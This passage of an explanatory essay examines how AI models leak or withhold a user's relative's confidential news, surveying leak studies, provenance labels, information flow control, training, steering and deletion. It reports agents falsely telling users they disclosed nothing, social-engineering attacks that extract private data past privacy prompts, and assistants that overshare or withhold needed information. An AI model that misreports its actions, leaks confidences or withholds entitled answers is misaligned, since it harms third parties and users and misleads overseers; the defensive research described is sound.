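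The models were fairly old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents also belonged to one system, and some people wouldn't call it a leak when parts of the same system share too much. But the brother's assistant belongs to somebody else, so an unnecessary fact in a message to it has already reached an outsider.

In a separate set of runs, a privacy instruction reduced leakage in final outputs from 48% to 19%, but only from 31% to 29% in the internal channels. A prototype filter on those channels cut leakage from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%.

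Giving each person a separate agent helps somewhat. In *PiSAs*, a single agent with everyone's information misused 36.8% of the facts it should have left out, averaged over eight models. With one agent per person and direct messages between them, the rate fell to 19.0%, but the agents also gathered less of what they needed. Depending on the model and the arrangement, between 79.6% and 100% of runs with separate agents still leaked something or missed a required fact. Adding memory reduced improper sharing in messages, partly because the agents sent fewer messages, but more information ended up in memory that the wrong colleagues' agents could read.

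Undersharing is a problem here too. In tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to an answer, while GLM-5.3 scored 98.1 and 92.9. But the researchers specified who may know what in those tests, and no one has done this for Ana's family.

### Sending "in confidence" along with the news

The best message to the brother's assistant is "no diving on Tuesday", which needs no conditions. But sometimes the message has to include the reason. If the brother is choosing the country, his assistant may need to know about the pregnancy to avoid places with Zika, a virus that can harm a fetus. Suppose Ana agrees to share this as long as nobody at work finds out. The message then has to include that restriction, perhaps as a label: "About Ana. In confidence. For planning this trip. Family only, except in a medical emergency. Delete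 afterward."

*LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) proposes a label that records where a message came from. The receiving agent copies the label into its memory and onto anything it derives from the message, then checks the label before taking a protected action. A label for Ana would need to persist in the same way. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) similarly argues that a policy should follow information through databases, files and prompts, whatever form the information takes.

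Leaks are difficult to detect when agents paraphrase. El Yagoubi and colleagues found that 82% of the leaks they classified by type were rewordings or similar disclosures that simple pattern matching would miss. For example, "Ana can't go to Brazil this year" may reveal that Ana is pregnant without mentioning it.

A label also needs someone to enforce it. *MNC* (2026) proposes "disclosure contracts", which limit both what an agent discloses and what the recipient may do with it later. The application or another authority, not the receiving agent, issues the contract, and a monitor enforces it on every channel. A company could set this up for its own agents. But if Maya and her brother use assistants from different developers, neither developer controls the other's monitor.

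Verified identity would at least establish whose assistant is asking. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes chains that record on whose behalf each agent acts, including designs in which every agent signs its own step. The signatures also serve as an audit trail, but requiring every agent to sign isn't always enforceable across mixed systems.

An agent's own account can't replace such a trail. *AgentTell* (2026) examined 4,663 sessions in which web-browsing agents had leaked something about their users. In 34.5% of them, the agent told the user that it had disclosed no personal details. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) therefore monitors the tools agents use instead of relying on labels the agents supply, so it can recognize a phone number from the contacts app when another agent puts it in an email. But it can trace only what passes through the points it monitors,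 and a hint about a pregnancy is much harder to recognize than a phone number.

Existing protocols cover little of this. The best known are Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025 for communication between agents, and the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect models to tools and data. The table compares the 2025 versions of both protocols with what Ana would need. Later versions may include more.

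| What Ana would need | In the 2025 protocols? |
|---|---|
| Proof of whose assistant is asking | Partly: they support logins, and Agent2Agent lets an agent sign its description of itself, but neither proves that its user is Ana's brother |
| A stated purpose that binds the recipient | No: a login can limit what an agent may access, but not why it uses it |
| A label saying "in confidence" | Not as a standard term, though developers can add their own data to messages |
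| Terms on copying and deletion | No: only proposals |
| An audit trail across developers | No: each developer can keep its own logs, and signed chains are mostly research designs |

### If the news reaches Ana's boss

Suppose the brother plays football every week with Ana's boss. While arranging a match, his assistant tells the boss's assistant that the brother will be away because "the family is traveling before Ana's baby arrives", a sentence the brother never wrote or read.

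*Agents of Chaos* leaves open who is responsible for harm further down a chain like this. A sensible first question is who knew about the condition Ana set. If Maya's assistant sent the news without it, most of the fault lies on Maya's side. If Maya only asked for a trip plan and never chose to give a reason, her assistant's developer deserves more of the blame than she does. The brother's assistant also bears some blame, because a well-designed assistant should hesitate to tell anyone's boss about a pregnancy, whether or not the news came with a condition.

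If the brother's assistant received the label but lost or ignored it, that assistant's developer should answer for the breach. If the brother saw the label and told his assistant to mention the baby anyway, the brother should answer for it.

English law already treats people in roughly this way. In the *Spycatcher* case of 1988, about a former spy's memoirs, Lord Goff explained that a duty of confidence arises when someone receives confidential information with notice that it is confidential, even if they never promised to keep it secret. A label could provide that notice, but one read only by the brother's assistant might not count as notice to the brother, so the assistant should show it to him.

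Ana would have trouble getting this far. She knows only that her boss has congratulated her, and any of several relatives could have told him. The records that would show how he found out are split among up to three developers, and she may not be a customer of any of them. If those records quote the messages, they also add more copies of her secret. Developers could instead log that one assistant passed a labeled item to another, without recording its contents.

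Even a perfect log can't make Maya's boss forget the news, so the breach is easiest to prevent in the first message, before the news leaves Maya's assistant. The assistant could say only "no diving on Tuesday" and, if the other side asks why, check with Maya before giving a reason.

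## What makes an assistant respect the norms more often?

A developer can try several ways to get Maya's assistant to write "no diving on Tuesday" instead of Ana's news. The developer can prompt the model to think about privacy before it writes, or train it to do so unprompted. The developer can also keep the news where the model can't send it, or have the assistant ask someone when in doubt and delete what it no longer needs.

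### Prompting the model to think first

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to respect privacy in its prompt. Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) quotes CIMemories' conclusion that such prompts lead models to share "everything or nothing". Newer models did better than that in *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 200 tasks and counted both leaks and omissions of needed information. With a privacy prompt, GPT-5.5's leak rate fell from 23.3% to 14.5%, and it omitted no more than before. Claude Opus 4.7's leak rate fell from 34.1% to 22.8%, but its omission rate rose from 10.8% to 16.5%.

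Once a model has a task, its reasoning often omits a general instruction. In *Privacy in Action*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that a model correctly classed private details as sensitive 98.0% of the time, yet leaked some in 33.1% of cases. When it leaked, its written reasoning rarely mentioned privacy and focused on finishing the task.

Their remedy, PrivacyChecker, is a longer prompt that takes the model through three steps:

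1. List every information flow that the task involves, with all five parameters.
2. For each flow, answer "yes" or "no" to whether it is appropriate, and give a short reason.
3. Write the message, leaving out or generalizing anything that got a "no".

On 493 PrivacyLens cases, this cut GPT-4o's leak rate from 33.1% to 8.3% and DeepSeek-R1's from 36.1% to 7.3%. Qwen3-14B leaked in 15.9% of cases when it wrote down its judgments of the flows, but in 30.6% when it judged them silently.

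The researchers also read all 36 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 still leaked. In 18, it had wrongly judged the flow acceptable. In 11, it had judged correctly and then disclosed the detail anyway, and in three it had overlooked the flow. (Unreliable scoring explained the other four.)

PrivacyChecker is less effective in more complicated tasks. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* reports tests of OpenAI's o3 with live tools such as Gmail and Notion. In tasks with two tools, o3 leaked 6.7% of the time with PrivacyChecker and 24.3% with an ordinary privacy prompt. With three tools, the figures were 16.7% and 28.6%.

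Another option is to give the decision to a separate model. In *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants*, a supervisor looks at each field of a form, completes an "information flow card" with the parameters and decides whether the assistant may answer. The model that fills in the form never handles the fields the supervisor rejects. With Gemini Ultra, a single model that censored itself filled in 21% of the fields it should have left blank. Using the supervisor reduced this to 1% and raised the share of necessary fields filled in correctly from 79% to 86%.

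But a supervisor that gave only a yes or no, without the card, already reduced leakage to 3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from separating the decision from the writing, and contextual integrity added a little more. With the smaller Gemini Pro, the card raised leakage from 1% to 4%, though it helped the assistant fill in more of the necessary fields.

Suppose Maya's assistant fills in such a card before writing to her brother's assistant. The subject is Ana, the information type is health news, and the transmission principle is that Ana spoke in confidence. A good model would probably withhold the pregnancy and write "no diving". But if the stored note contains only "Ana is pregnant", the model has to guess the transmission principle. The travel insurer's form is harder, because the card can describe the conflict between answering truthfully and keeping Ana's confidence but can't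 settle it.

### Training the model

Training is meant to build this judgment into the model. In the newest method, Tamber and colleagues had 599 people compare pairs of agent responses, mark what each leaked or left out, say which they preferred and explain why. During training, a small model writes four responses to a task. A judge model compares them two at a time, guided by people's comments on two earlier responses to the same task, and each response's reward is its average margin over the others. A response less than half as long as those earlier ones loses points, so the model can't score well by saying almost nothing.

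After this training, the small model Nemotron-3-Nano-4B leaked information in 28.6% of tasks, down from 56.1%. It still left out something the recipient needed in 51.2% of tasks. Only 32.6% of its responses had neither fault, about half the share for GPT-5.5 without a privacy prompt.

This dataset suits Ana better than CIMemories, in which the user is always the subject. Tamber and colleagues balanced their scenarios among those about the user, someone else and several people. But the annotators were strangers judging invented cases, and they agreed only 78.4% of the time on whether a response leaked information.

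Lan, Inan and colleagues, in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier used a simpler reward and only about 700 examples, all invented by a model. Each example has keywords that the response should contain and keywords that it shouldn't. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), a dissertation that reproduces the study, gives the reward as

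*R* = *a*/*A* − *d*/*D*

The response contains *a* of the *A* required keywords and *d* of the *D* restricted ones. (A response in the wrong format scores −1.)

In the restaurant booking, the required keywords are "six", "Friday", "seven" and "nuts", and the restricted ones are "pregnant" and "employer". The message "A table for six on Friday at seven, please. My sister is pregnant, so no raw fish" scores 3/4 − 1/2 = 0.25. A message that gives the booking details and the nut allergy without mentioning the pregnancy scores 1. But "A table for six on Friday at seven, please. My sister is expecting, so no nuts or raw fish" also scores 1, even though it reveals the pregnancy, because "expecting" is not a restricted keyword.

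Even this crude reward taught models something that carried over to PrivacyLens, which played no part in the training. Microsoft reports that Mistral-7B's leakage there fell from 47.9% to 31.1% with no loss of helpfulness. Prompting the same model to reason about contextual integrity reduced leakage slightly more, to 28.8%, but lowered its helpfulness from 1.78 to 1.17 out of 3. Llama-3.1-8B, which leaked less to begin with, became slightly more helpful, but its leakage barely changed (18.2% before and 18.5% after). When Tamber and colleagues trained Nemotron with this reward, it leaked less, but its omissions rose from 53.4% to 61.5%.

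The training examples cover a principle called confidentiality, but there it means leaving out information unrelated to the task or the people involved. Ana's pregnancy is related to the family trip, so a model could learn that principle perfectly and still tell the brother's assistant about it.

### How later training can undo it

An assistant that respects contextual norms can stop doing so after its next update. For *Privacy Collapse*, researchers wrote two equally useful answers to each of 3,000 office requests. In one set, the assistant asked before using information from other emails or files, while in the other it used whatever seemed relevant without asking. Neither set contained a privacy violation.

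Models trained on the answers in which the assistant didn't ask first lost an average of 70.2% of their accuracy on the PrivacyLens questions, while models trained on the answers in which it asked lost less than 1.5%. Training on empathetic conversations or real customer support reduced accuracy by 17% to 24%. Training on computer code that prints its internal variables also reduced accuracy, but training on school mathematics barely did.

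The models trained on empathy and customer support changed by at most 2% on a test of harmful behavior, so a developer that ran only its usual safety tests would have missed the problem. This especially concerns always-present assistants, because developers probably want them to be warm and to act without being asked. An assistant that wrote only "no diving" in the spring might start giving the reason for the restriction after an update in the fall.

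Removing the worst tenth of the empathetic conversations helped somewhat. GPT-4o mini's loss fell from 24.3% to 14.9%.

It may also be possible to correct a model without retraining it. Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, looked at the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it reads. They found separate directions in these numbers for the information type, the recipient and the transmission principle. Their method, called steering, adds all three directions to the model's internal state *h* while it writes:

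*h*′ = *h* + *α*(*v*_type + *v*_recipient + *v*_principle)

Here *α* sets the steering strength. In 200 role-play scenarios, Llama-3.1-8B leaked 42.5% of the time without steering and at most 5% with it. (The paper gives both 5% and 0.5% for the steered rate.) On the ConfAIde test, steering cut its leakage from 24.1% to zero but raised the older Llama-2's from 23.7% to 43.3%. Steering Llama-3.1 along only one of the three directions, at half strength, more than doubled its leakage.

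These results fit the other evidence that models represent norms they don't follow. But the remedy works on one model and backfires on another, so it needs testing on each model. Strong steering can also make a model's writing worse overall.

### Keeping the news out of reach

Prompts and training leave the decision to a model, which an outsider may be able to confuse. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) disguised requests for private facts as ordinary shared work. Their attacks extracted 43.8% to 75.6% of the private items from an agent whose prompt set out strict steps for checking identity and consent. In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, one of the attacks got 34.7% of the private items past PrivacyChecker. The prompts failed because the model that read the attacker's words also decided whether the privacy rules applied.

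Information flow control takes much of that decision away from the model. The system labels each item with the people who may read it and tracks the label as the assistant uses the item. *Flowsh* (2026) states the basic rule that data may leave only if every recipient may read it. When the assistant combines two items with reader lists *R* and *R*′, only people on both lists may read the result, so its list is *R* ∩ *R*′ in the notation of *APPA* (2026).

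| What the assistant has read | Who may read what it writes next |
|---|---|
| The trip dates | Maya, Ana, their brother, the insurer |
| Ana's news | Maya, Ana |
| Both | Maya, Ana |

If the assistant then writes to the brother's assistant, ordinary code blocks the message. In *APPA*, these checks hold whatever the model does, so neither an outsider's tricks nor a model that discloses too much can get around them.

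But the code also blocks "no diving on Tuesday", and even the trip dates, because the assistant wrote them after reading Ana's news. An assistant that remembers a month of conversations could soon be barred from sending anything to anyone. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion. It suggests estimating how much each output reveals about the labeled data, instead of treating every output as equally secret. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a design that keeps untrusted data away from the planning model so that its label doesn't become too strict. A developer could handle secrets similarly and let one model plan the trip without reading Ana's news.

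Shim and colleagues' own system, FlowSeal, uses code to intercept every outgoing message. If the assistant has read a protected record and the recipient isn't authorized, a second model compares the record with the message and labels the message "safe" or "blocked". The second model isn't given the conversation, so an outsider can't easily manipulate it. Across all their tests, between 0% and 3.3% of private items leaked, and none leaked in the test with real accounts.

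FlowSeal still needs a model's judgment to tell a harmless message from a leak. When the researchers replaced the second model with a rule that blocked every message to an unknown recipient, the agent completed no tasks. The second model's instructions also require it to block anything derived from a protected record, even indirectly, which on a strict reading includes "no diving on Tuesday".

FlowSeal does have one big advantage for Ana. It asks each record's owner for permission, so it would ask Ana rather than Maya. But a remark at dinner has only a voice to identify the speaker, whereas an email has a sender's address. If the watch doesn't identify the news as Ana's, it can't give the note the right owner. *SPA* (2026) similarly points out that the guarantees of more detailed policies depend on someone having written each policy correctly and completely.

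A system built mainly to stop attackers may not help Ana either. *Flowsh* also describes a looser policy that lets data reach unauthorized readers if nobody hostile influenced the decision. That policy would let Maya's assistant volunteer the pregnancy to explain a change of plan, because nobody hostile is involved.

An older and simpler design limits the assistant's data before it talks to anyone. In *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), one model selects the minimum data needed for a task, based only on the user's request and stored information. A second model talks to the third party and can access only that data. An ordinary Gemini Ultra agent protected 94% of the data it should have withheld, but only 45% when the third party invented a special reason for asking. With the two-model design, it protected 97% under the same attack.

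This would work well for the restaurant, which doesn't need to know about the pregnancy. It would work less well for the trip, because the first model selects facts and doesn't rewrite them. If it selects "Ana is pregnant", the second model can reveal it. If it leaves the fact out, the second model may agree to a day of diving. The first model would need to pass on a new fact, "Ana can't dive", without the reason. For the insurer's form, the first model might well include the pregnancy in the minimum, and then the separation wouldn't protect Ana.

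### When to ask

An assistant that isn't sure can ask the user. The supervisor in the form-filling study could answer "ask the user" as well as yes or no, and Bagdasarian and colleagues let the third party's extra requests go to the user for approval. The results in *Privacy Collapse* suggest that training an assistant to ask before it moves information between settings does little harm to its judgment elsewhere.

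Asking users about everything would tire them. The eight people who labeled the form-filling data left 232 combinations of field and form as "unsure" and agreed that only 50 were necessary, so an assistant that asked about every disputed field could interrupt its user several times per form. Participants in Cuadra and colleagues' study found even a small set of such questions tiring.

A simple way to decide is to compare costs. Let *p* be the probability that a flow breaks a norm, *H* the harm if it does, *W* the harm of wrongly withholding the information, and *c* the cost of a question, including any delay. On average, sharing costs *pH*, withholding costs (1 − *p*)*W*, and asking costs *c* if the answer is reliable. The assistant should choose the cheapest. The numbers below are invented, but they show how the same secret calls for different behavior:

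| Who wants to know about the pregnancy | *p* | *H* | *W* | *c* | Share | Withhold | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A restaurant | 0.95 | 100 | 1 | 2 | 95 | 0.05 | 2 | Withhold |
| The brother's assistant | 0.3 | 100 | 10 | 2 | 30 | 7 | 2 | Ask |
| A paramedic, after Ana collapses | 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 | 500 | 1 | 9,900 | 500 | Share |

The model still has to estimate *p*, and it won't ask about a flow it confidently misjudges. Half of DeepSeek-R1's remaining leaks were misjudgments of this kind.

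An assistant may also ask too rarely. In one of Shim and colleagues' tests, the data's owner would consent whenever the agent asked. FlowSeal's agent shared only 32.7% of the records it could have, compared with 61% to 86% for agents that relied on prompts. This was mainly because FlowSeal's agent was less likely to ask. Simulated people gave the answers, so the test can't measure how many questions a real person would tolerate.

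If the question is about Ana's pregnancy, the assistant should ask Maya whether Ana would mind, rather than whether Maya would. Maya may have to call her sister to find out.

### When to forget

People forget most of what they hear at dinner, which protects the people who said it, and a deletion schedule can restore some of that protection. If each message has a 5% chance of leaking Ana's news, the chance of at least one leak over 40 messages is 87%. If the assistant writes 40 messages a month but deletes the news after a week, it writes only about ten with the news in memory, and the chance falls to 40%.

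Deletion after a week would keep the news out of Maya's monthly summary, and out of the insurer's form if she booked the trip later in the month. It wouldn't affect a transcript that went to the developer during dinner, or anything the brother's assistant had already received.

Deleting everything on the same schedule would imitate human forgetting poorly, though. Maya will remember that Ana is pregnant and allergic to nuts long after she has forgotten what they ate. An assistant that deletes both facts after a week might book Ana a diving trip or a restaurant that cooks with peanuts. Varying the schedule with the purpose of each note would be better. The assistant could keep the allergy until someone corrects it, delete the restaurant booking the next morning, and replace "Ana is pregnant" with "no diving for Ana" until the trip is over. The replacement still hints at the pregnancy, but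 it would reveal less if it leaked.

Deletion also has to cover any packing list or summary in which the assistant has used the news. FlowSeal gives any summary the same restrictions as the records it was made from, and a developer could carry over an expiry date in the same way.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Lost tasks | Delay | Interruptions | What the model still has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
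| PrivacyChecker | GPT-4o's helpfulness fell from 2.69 to 2.45 out of 3 | Extra reasoning before each message | None | Everything |
| Training with the keyword reward | Little change in helpfulness on PrivacyLens | Some reasoning before each answer | None | Everything |
| AirGapAgent | A small loss | An extra step before each conversation | When a third party needs more than the minimum | What the minimum is |
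| FlowSeal | 72.4% of harmless tasks completed, against 75.9% for the best prompt | 37% longer than with no defense | 0.71 requests per run when sharing was legitimate | Whether a message reveals a protected record |
| Deletion by date | Anything that needed the deleted note | None | None | Nothing, if the dates are fixed |

FlowSeal's drawbacks seem small for the protection it gives, especially since the prompt that completed 75.9% of harmless tasks leaked up to 54.7% of private items under attack. The extra computing cost less than two cents per run. But these tests used written records with known owners. A watch would also have to label everything it heard, and the table doesn't include that work or the mistakes it would cause.

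Only the fixed deletion dates and the checks against a list of readers work without a model's judgment, and both depend on correct labels. If Ana's news is labeled "Ana's, in confidence", ordinary code can keep it from the insurer and the brother's assistant every time. But a model has to add that label, from half a sentence in a noisy room. A developer with limited time should probably work hardest on the labels, and have the watch ask Maya about uncertain ones before it saves the note. That would take one question after dinner, while she still remembers what Ana said.
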